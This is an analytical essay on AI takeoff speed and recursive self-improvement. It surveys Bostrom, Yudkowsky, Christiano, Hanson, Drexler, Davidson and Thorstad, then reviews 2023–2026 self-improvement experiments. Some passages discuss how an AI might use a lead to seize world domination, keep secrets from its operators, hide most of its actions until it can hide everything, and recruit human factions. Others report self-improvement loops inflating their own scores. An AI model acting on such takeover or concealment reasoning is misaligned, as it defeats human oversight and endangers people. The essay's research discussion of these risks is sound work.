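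Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals 1/*I*. Dividing *I* by 1/*I* gives d*I*/d*t* = *I*², whose solution is *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *I*₀*t*). As *t* approaches 1/*I*₀, the denominator approaches zero and *I* approaches infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, as in Solomonoff's model. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes six months, infinitely many occur within a year.

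In Bostrom's own example, the outside help continues. At first, a constant outside effort *c* doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, so d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. At crossover, the system's contribution equals *c*, which doubles the total effort. From then on, d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7. Capacity has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months after crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity. Bostrom noted that physical limits would stop the process first.

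Bostrom chose 18 months to match Moore's law combined with advances in software. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so he assumed that it does. But according to Yudkowsky, the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Intel invested exponentially more money and research time in each generation of chips, although computing power grew faster still. If effort had grown as fast as computing power, recalcitrance would have been constant, and the system's growth after crossover would be merely exponential. If effort grew more slowly than computing power, recalcitrance fell, but less steeply than 1/*I*, and the curve would still reach infinity in finite time, but later. This reasoning uses computing power as a measure of intelligence, which it may not be.

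Rising recalcitrance has the opposite effect. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) assumes that effort and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence. Their ratio then approaches a constant, so intelligence grows by about the same amount each year instead of exploding. That growth could still be fast if the constant were large. Benthall wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses what happens once the easiest improvements are gone, and argues that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance rose slightly.

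Benthall also gave a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise. A program that predicts by updating probabilities can improve its accuracy, its speed, its starting assumptions or its data. Its accuracy has an upper limit, and its hardware limits its speed. It cannot improve its starting assumptions by reasoning alone, and it has to get new data from the outside world. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could become superintelligent just by editing its own code. The argument is weaker when a project can buy chips and run experiments, and it does not show how close the first human-level machine would be to these limits.

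### Why speed affects the number of contenders

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* moves from speed to concentration. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. To judge how far apart rivals usually are, Bostrom compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategic technologies:

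| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

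These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. With a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible, and Bostrom showed that a leader might win even if a rival had already started its own takeoff. If a takeoff takes nine months to reach crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, a leader that starts six months ahead finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches crossover.

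The table supports the claim that rivals are often months or years apart. It is poor evidence that they would stay that far apart during a takeoff, because the gaps come from a time when technology advanced at an ordinary pace. In the example, the rival also learns nothing from the leader that would shorten its own nine months. Bostrom accepted that imitation helps followers, but thought it might stop helping once the leader had moved to technology that the followers could not use. Katja Grace objected that if most of the improvement before crossover still comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving at a similar rate.

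Bostrom thought the winning project might be small if success depended on a few principles and most earlier research was public, but would have to be large if the system had many parts that needed careful tuning. He also expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, so the builders might not remain in control.

### Why an AI might use its lead

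None of the leads in the table ended in world domination, not even the United States' four-year nuclear monopoly. Bostrom gave risk aversion as one explanation. A participant in Katja Grace's reading group illustrated it with a hypothetical attack that would have given the United States an even chance of global supremacy or destruction. The country would probably have refused, because it already had a lot to lose. But if an AI valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity and controlled 1 per cent of what it wanted, an even chance of getting everything would be worth fifty times as much to it as keeping what it had. It might also lack the moral rules that stop people from taking such gambles.

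Bostrom's other reason is that an AI could keep a secret and follow a long plan more easily than a government could. A government depends on officials, soldiers and voters who may refuse, leak plans or change sides, while the parts of an AI need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. These arguments apply when the AI itself makes the decision and has goals of the right kind. If people control the AI, their caution and disagreements still affect what it does.

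The AI would also have to turn its intelligence into power. *Superintelligence 8* discusses a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In KatjaGrace's group, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men. Others replied that the conquistadors had relied on local allies and on diseases the inhabitants had no immunity to. A later commenter answered that an AI might also recruit human factions, so the need for allies does not rule out a takeover.

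### What the model argues and what it assumes

Bostrom argued at length that effort would increase and that recalcitrance might be low, but he gave much less support for other steps in his argument. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs chapter 4 in ten steps and has to supply several assumptions, including that crossover comes soon unless growth is already explosive, and that recalcitrance rises little between crossover and superintelligence. The table lists the main claims and the observations that would count against each.

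| Claim | Support | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalcitrance is low around the human level. | Argued from possible cases, such as unread text and spare hardware. | The first systems near that level have already used most available text and very large computers. |
| Optimization power rises. | Argued from growing investment and the AI's own contribution. | AI takes over research tasks, but the total useful effort barely grows. |
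| Crossover follows soon. | Mostly assumed. | Systems match human researchers for years while most of their improvement still comes from people and outside suppliers. |
| Recalcitrance stays low enough after crossover. | Mostly assumed. | Each gain takes longer than the last, although the AI doing the work is more capable. |
| The leader stays ahead. | Argued from past technology races. | Followers catch up faster as progress accelerates. |
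| The holder of the advantage uses it. | Argued from the possible goals and unity of an AI. | Advanced systems remain under divided human control, or reliably decline to seek power. |

Such a test cannot disprove Bostrom's equation, because nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. He proposed calculating it from the effort and the rate of improvement, so any history of progress will fit some recalcitrance curve. The lack of units adds to the problem, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest weakness in his argument is that he neglects the question of what intelligence is. The model makes a testable prediction only if someone specifies the curve and a way to measure intelligence before seeing the results. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2013, when he asked each side to write down its assumptions about returns and say which of them past growth could disprove.

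## The case for a gradual and widely shared takeoff, 2018–2024

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed in a way that anyone could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

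"Slow" is a misleading word for this path. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with the 3 or 4 per cent typical of recent decades. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the second took 600, and the one that ended in 1860 took 100. The shortest, which ended in 1975, took 15. A four-year doubling would be almost four times as fast, and the one-year doubling would be four times as fast again. The list shows how unusual such growth would be, but it is weaker evidence that such growth will happen, because doubling times stopped shrinking in the 1970s.

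### Why a weaker self-improver should come first

Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone can build a slightly worse one that would have almost as large an effect. Its owners would put it to work, so AI would already have transformed the world by the time the stronger system arrived.

Christiano applied the same argument to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it. In a written debate three years later (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he expected that at some point AI would make the whole field advance twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had described the same kind of shrinking series, so Christiano accepted that there could be an intelligence explosion but denied that it would begin abruptly.

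In another part of his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that when AI overtakes people as the main source of progress, it would be improving itself about as fast as people had been improving it. If it could improve itself much faster, it would have overtaken them earlier. He guessed that AI systems would then take about a year to become twice as impactful, rather than a few weeks.

This reasoning assumes that people use each system as soon as it becomes useful. Christiano accepted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed course.

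Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble human ones but who have no science at all. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness at science or engineering, so their lack of it is weak evidence of what a designer would get from a brain slightly worse than a human's. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise steadily because developers try to make every version useful.

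World output is an imperfect measure of how gradual a takeoff is. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect the total. A commenter replied with an example in which AI can fully substitute for people and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from about 1 to 100 per cent of human output, which together with ordinary growth more than doubles the economy, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. The preceding four years would look fairly normal, so the takeoff would count as fast even though AI output grew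 just as smoothly.

### How often technologies jump

Christiano's first premise is partly a claim about the history of technology, and there is some evidence on it. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), Katja Grace and three colleagues looked for inventions that had arrived far ahead of the trend. They collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, chose a measure of progress for each, and worked out how fast that measure had been improving.

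They then expressed each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, a hundred years of progress has happened in five, so the jump counts as a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation.

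In 38 trends, they found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. These came from 63 separate events, only ten of which produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Eighteen of the trends had no discontinuity at all. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in message speed. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition accuracy also had no such jump in 2012, when AlexNet won a competition and greatly increased interest in neural networks, although the comparison covered only two earlier years.

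Since the researchers chose technologies that looked discontinuous, they treated their figures as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump. The results also varied with what they measured:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities of ten years or more | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of the largest ship | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical feature, such as the intensity of a light source | 8 | 8 | 3 |
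| How well a product serves its purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

This pattern fits Christiano's answer about chimpanzees. Jumps were common in single features and rare in measures close to what people wanted, although six trends are a small sample. The pattern is only partly reassuring. The researchers found no clear jump in the explosive power per dollar of nuclear weapons, but a weapon that releases thousands of times more energy for its weight can change a war even if it is expensive. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might be an exception to the pattern. It describes the arguments for this as "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

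### Improvement without a self-improver

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether recursive improvement needed a self-improving agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that writers on superintelligence usually imagine it as a single mind that pursues goals. He suggested looking instead at the research and development that produces AI systems.

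Research and development consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, writing code and testing results. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, with a different system for each, and every improved tool helps them make the next. Drexler (2019) called this "recursive technology improvement" in his talk slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. The loop spans the whole development process, so no program has to understand or rewrite itself.

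If this process could produce a new service for any task people wanted done, the services together would be as general as a general intelligence, even though no single service would be. Customers could still order agents, but as one product among many. The wiki entry *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler as saying that agents are not "a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves". This challenges the design of Yudkowsky's seed AI, which accumulates improvements inside one program. Drexler's model spreads the improvements over many tools, which different organisations could in principle develop and sell.

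A weakness of the model is that somebody has to combine the services into long projects. Planning and coordinating those projects is also worth automating, and a system that did it well would behave much like an agent. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which followed several months of conversations with Drexler, calls his model important but doubts many of his conclusions. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his report's abstract model had fitted reality quite well, but acknowledged that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

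### What Yudkowsky and Christiano would bet on

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* section by section. He accepted that every powerful technology has precursors, but denied that the precursors must have a comparable effect. He could think of no earlier company that had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and reached 10 per cent of its value. He also argued that some abilities matter only when they are complete. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, but might act once it could hide everything.

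He again compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that a slightly worse self-improver must have a slightly smaller effect, but it is a weaker argument for a sudden takeoff, because doubling at a factor of 1.001 takes about 693 generations. That is nearly two years if a generation lasts a day and 58 years if it lasts a month.

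Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day, but that getting permission to sell it took years. He mainly expected world output to keep growing by about 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors had plenty of room for growth, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them.

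Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a very valuable approach to AI could go largely unnoticed. Christiano attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, to the work moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He thought such a jump was much less likely in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars and found the easy improvements. He estimated that the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected it to spend far more before AI became transformative. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

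Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from places where few people are investing. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport. He accepted that AGI might come from a crowded and profitable field, but wanted evidence for this rather than a presumption.

Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on the income from Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released. Christiano expected that income to climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two, so he suggested betting on anything except Christiano's curve. Christiano did not want to bet against stagnation, because a big jump in value was the only outcome that would have surprised him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. They also saw problems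 with income as a measure, since programmers might be slow to adopt a much better tool and competition might keep its price far below its value.

A year of 10 per cent growth in world output was a more promising test. Christiano thought such a year very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that growth rate would be hard to reach, and agreed that if AI clearly caused it, events would look more like Christiano's prediction. But his own view did not rule out such a year, and he could win a bet against it only if the world ended first.

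Yudkowsky and Christiano found few good bets because they both expected AI products to improve for some time. Yudkowsky's confident predictions were about what would happen after AI crossed a threshold, and he doubted that anyone could measure the overall rate of AI progress before then. Christiano predicted years of smooth improvement, so seeing them is evidence for his view. It is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky's, because he had allowed for them. Christiano reasonably added that if the two views made the same predictions about the near future, Yudkowsky should not count past developments as a success for his own.

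### How long a gradual takeoff would take

Christiano's definition specifies the order of events but not how long they take. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defined takeoff by what AI can do. It begins when AI could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily perform all of them. Takeoff can therefore end before regulators or customers have allowed AI to do most of the work. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, likewise separates how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world grows.

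In the model, an AI's ability depends on effective compute, meaning the computing power used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The inputs include the effective compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task, how much less is needed for AI that can do 20 per cent of them, how fast spending grows, and how much research it takes to improve chips and algorithms. In the simulation, more effective compute produces an AI that can automate more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up research on hardware and algorithms. The investment and research provide more effective compute for the next AI, and the cycle repeats.

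Davidson's best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to perform 100 per cent of tasks as to perform 20 per cent. In his simulations, the median time for this increase was about three years, which implies that effective compute grows more than twentyfold a year on average. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson expected AI to become significantly superhuman within a year of the end of takeoff.

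Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, his personal estimates gave about a 10 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than three months, 25 per cent to less than a year, 50 per cent to less than three years and 80 per cent to less than ten. He warned that these numbers were not robust. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the size of the gap. At the same average pace, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half to cross, and a million-fold gap would take four and a half years. The pace is also uncertain, because it depends on how quickly companies can raise spending and how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

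The result also depends on which tasks AI automates first. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could do 20 per cent of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20 per cent of AI research. This shortens the takeoff as he defined it. His estimates were longer when he measured from 20 to 100 per cent of AI research instead.

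The model quantifies Christiano's picture, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's. It treats a new insight as an increase in algorithmic efficiency and assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. It leaves out the possibility of a threshold above which a system suddenly becomes able to do a much wider range of things.

### Diminishing returns

Christiano, Drexler and Davidson all thought AI could speed up its own development. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argued that this claim rests on implausible assumptions about growth and needs extraordinary evidence. He gave four further reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow any process with many parts, physical limits constrain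 hardware, and increases in computing power produce proportionally much smaller increases in intelligence.

Most of these reasons also count against a gradual takeoff. Christiano's path requires the doubling time of world output to fall from about twenty years to four and then to one. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough to prevent any acceleration, neither kind of takeoff would happen. Thorstad drew on an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But density that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty years. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers could have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research. Falling returns to research are therefore compatible with acceleration,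 and the growth models of 2024–2026 are used to examine how steep the fall would have to be to prevent it.

The argument about bottlenecks is a bigger problem for Christiano's prediction, that a four-year doubling of world output would come first, than for Yudkowsky's. Output cannot double in four years unless people or machines build many factories, power lines and mines, which takes time. An AI that improves its own software inside a data centre avoids most of these delays, though it still needs chips and time for experiments.

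Davidson had already allowed for weak returns to computing power, since his best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. Even weaker returns would lengthen his takeoff, but they would also make a sudden one less likely. Physical limits matter less for either view. They don't rule out human-level intelligence, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the economy could change enormously before AI got close to them. A gradual takeoff also carries a burden of proof, because sustained world growth of 19 per cent a year would be extraordinary too.

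### Gradual but not necessarily shared

These arguments about speed do not show who would own the AI. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson allows AGI to be either one unified system or many systems that work together, and a single company could own either. One company could also own all of Drexler's services and refuse to sell those most useful for research. Christiano came closest to arguing for a shared takeoff, because he expected competitors to exploit every profitable step, but he assumed this competition at the outset. World output could double in four years even if one company captured most of the growth.

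The chip industry shows that steady progress can coexist with a persistent leader. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was ahead of its rivals, as Intel had been before it, even though companies were competing to invest billions in small improvements. Christiano agreed that a company could still pull ahead in such an industry, but thought it would be hard. He also estimated that Nvidia, which designs AI chips, sold them at about ten times their cost. He predicted that it would not be able to keep such a large markup and would fall behind other companies that benefited from AI. He had lost a similar bet over the previous year. In 2024, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world.

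A gradual takeoff can also leave a follower far behind. If effective compute grew exponentially by a factor of 10,000 over three years, a project six months behind the leader would have less than a quarter as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts study, has argued that a slow takeoff could still produce a dominant power. Rivals would have more time to catch up in three years than in three days, but they would still need enough chips, money and knowledge.

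## How language models improve, and how far they improve themselves, 2020–2026

Bostrom's equation has a single term for the effort to improve AI, and Davidson's model combines computing power and better algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. Since 2020, developers of language models have improved them by increasing five inputs: training compute, algorithmic efficiency, data, reinforcement learning environments, and the compute a model uses while answering.

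### The five inputs

More training compute lets a developer train a model with more weights, on more text, or both. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, predict how far a model's error in predicting text will fall as compute grows, but not how useful the model will be. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that people do not always find a model more productive when it is more accurate on paper.

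Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same result from less compute. In 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had only a quarter as many weights but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests. Efficiency gains multiply hardware gains, so if a company doubles its compute and halves the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

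Data includes pretraining text and the smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples that developers use afterwards to shape a model's behaviour. A reinforcement learning environment is a task and a program that scores attempts at it, such as fixing a software bug and a set of tests that pass once the bug is gone. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits training on such automatically checkable tasks with several recent improvements, particularly in coding and mathematics.

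Finally, a model can use more compute on each answer by reasoning longer, trying several approaches or revising a draft. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites evidence that this can improve results more than spending the compute on a larger model. The extra compute leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer has to pay for it again with every answer.

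### Why a language model is not a seed AI

Yudkowsky's seed AI would understand and rewrite its own source code. A language model's abilities come mostly from its weights. Nobody wrote these by hand, researchers can only partly interpret them, and the model does not read or edit them as it runs. The model can write a better training program or choose better examples, but somebody must then train the successor. For a leading model, this takes a great many chips and weeks or months of computing, whereas a program might rewrite itself in minutes or hours.

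The scaffold is more like a seed AI, because it consists of ordinary code and instructions that a model can read and change within minutes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a self-improving system as fixed weights plus a changeable scaffold. It assumes that the weights ultimately limit what any scaffold can achieve, but warns that fixed weights don't imply improvement will level off soon, since the model may keep building tools that let it build further tools.

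The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats it as the theoretical ceiling of the field. Today's agents test whether a change helps instead of proving it. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes them editing their own scaffold and keeping whichever version scores higher. Testing is far easier than finding a proof, but a change can raise an agent's test score without helping elsewhere.

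### Scoring the 2008 debate

Hanson was closer to the truth about what progress requires. He expected it to take a large stock of content, a lot of money and many small innovations. Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote, and developers have added examples, environments and efficiency gains from many sources, so no single insight accounts for the progress since 2020.

But Yudkowsky was right that a machine would acquire the content by learning rather than from hand-written entries like Cyc's. Most language models use one general architecture, the transformer, and learn grammar, chemistry and programming from text by the same procedure. So far, he has been wrong that the machine would also find its own resources, because people still gather most of the data and buy the chips.

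Yudkowsky and Hanson were each right about different aspects of how easily improvements transfer. As Yudkowsky predicted, developers generally cannot insert part of one model's weights into a model of another design. But they can copy published methods and train one model on another's outputs (distillation). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had to forbid distillation in their experiments to ensure that gains came from the methods they were testing. They used small models from five organisations, all of which had published the weights. This is much like the sharing Hanson described. The most valuable methods may spread less easily. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from an outside assessment of its research because it might help other companies develop similar techniques.

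Yudkowsky predicted a single winner, while Hanson predicted many leading firms. The evidence so far favours Hanson, although Lambert sees only two or perhaps three companies forming an oligopoly with access to the best models. However, Yudkowsky's prediction applied only after an AI could improve itself well enough to sustain its own progress, and experiments on self-improvement give some idea of how far off that is.

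### Changing the scaffold

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (2023), was an early language-model version of recursive self-improvement. It starts with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the highest-scoring one. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the rewritten improver helped when the underlying model was GPT-4, but not when it was the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The loop therefore depended on a capable model and could not produce one.

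*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and stores its descendants in an archive, so that it can return to an older version and try another direction. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The system could not keep improving when the researchers kept the agent that made the edits fixed. It also made very little progress when they removed the archive, so that each edit started from the latest version. In this experiment, the system needed a population of versions to choose from, whereas the original idea of seed AI was a single line of self-improvement.

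*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a newer system that tries to improve agents that do AI research. It comes from Weco AI, a company that develops such agents. An inner agent tries to improve code for AI research tasks on a fixed budget. An outer agent studies the inner agent's code and results, then proposes a rewrite of that code. The system keeps the rewrite only if the new version's solutions score higher on data that the inner agent never sees. Every version has the same budget and underlying model, so a higher score should reflect better use of the same resources.

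In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which none of the tasks used for selection covered. This is good evidence that the loop produced a better agent, although the company was testing its own product. However, on two of the four outside benchmarks, the version from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

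### Changing the code that runs training

A language model can contribute more directly to the next model by improving the code that trains it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. DeepMind used it to improve a kernel, a small program that performs a basic operation on the chips that train its Gemini models. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

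These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so this was a case of AI helping to build its successor. But one round of improvement had only a small effect, and reducing the other 95 per cent of the training time would require other improvements.

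Other loops have changed the training method itself, on small models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which agents repeatedly edit the training code of a small language model and test each change in a short run. The company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline at training a small model quickly. In both cases the agents optimised a fixed measure, such as training speed or prediction error. Neither result shows how much of the gain would carry over to a large model, or whether users would notice it.

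### Changing the data or the weights

When a loop changes the training data or the weights directly, the result is a different model. These loops have a problem in common with scaffold loops, which is that the measure guiding the loop can improve much more than performance elsewhere. Chen, Zhu and Zheng collected examples from papers whose authors had reported both:

| What the loop changed | System | Result on the loop's own measure | Result elsewhere |
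|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Mendel Gödel Machine | Accuracy on 60 coding tasks rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent | Gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks |
| Scaffold | A version of RRSI without its protections against overfitting | 92.8, the highest score of any version | Within one point of the original scaffold |
| Training data | ECG-RSI | Error rate fell from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent over three rounds | Successive gains of 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points on seven benchmarks |
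| Weights | A self-play study, in which the model judged its own answers | Share of answers accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent | Accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed at 20 per cent |

Running a loop for longer can also make a model worse. With DataFoundry, another data loop, the model did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance questions from 66.1 to 58.3. In the self-play study, judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so using a different judge would not have solved the problem.

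The table gives examples of how gains can stop, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found such discrepancies in 24 of the 114 studies they examined, and most of the others did not report results in a way that would reveal one.

### Whether the improver gets better

An intelligence explosion requires each improved system to also be better at making the next improvement. The eight-day AIDE² run did not test this, because the outer agent that wrote the rewrites was the staff's own throughout.

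A fair test gives an old and a new improver the same starting system and budget, then compares what they produce. In the audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 26 studies claimed a better improver, but only four ran this test. STOP had mixed results, and the other three favoured the newer improver. In one, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated one added 7.2. In another, a single model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Gains appeared when a model judged the output, but scores on two benchmarks that tested it by running code stayed flat.

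Weco ran a similar comparison with one of its improved agents in the outer role. After three runs each, the improved agent ended at 0.780 and the staff's agent at 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive, explaining that noise accumulates across both loops and that more runs would have been too expensive. So there is some evidence that improvers can get better, but hardly any that they keep doing so. Showing that the gains compound would require a third improver that beats the second by an even larger margin, and a fourth that continues the trend.

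### Research without a score to optimise

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research that had no predefined score. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was whether changes to a model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

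For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents failed when those hypotheses ran into problems. The agent in the personality study had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting the loss of accuracy and concluded that no method of that kind could work, a conclusion that one of the authors called "a huge leap".

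The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular study with an agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent failed in similar ways, but used up its budget in just over two days.

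The evaluation covered only two questions, a small sample, and the graders were not independent. They knew that AI had written the papers, had their own approaches to the same questions, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Some of its lead authors were also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent, which they disclosed. The evaluators could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. But they published the reviews, and some of the failures were objective. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions.

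### Research with a score to optimise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom work at Anthropic. They used it to build automated alignment researchers, agents that look for training methods to correct bad behaviour in other models. They chose ten such behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

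Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method had to improve performance on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

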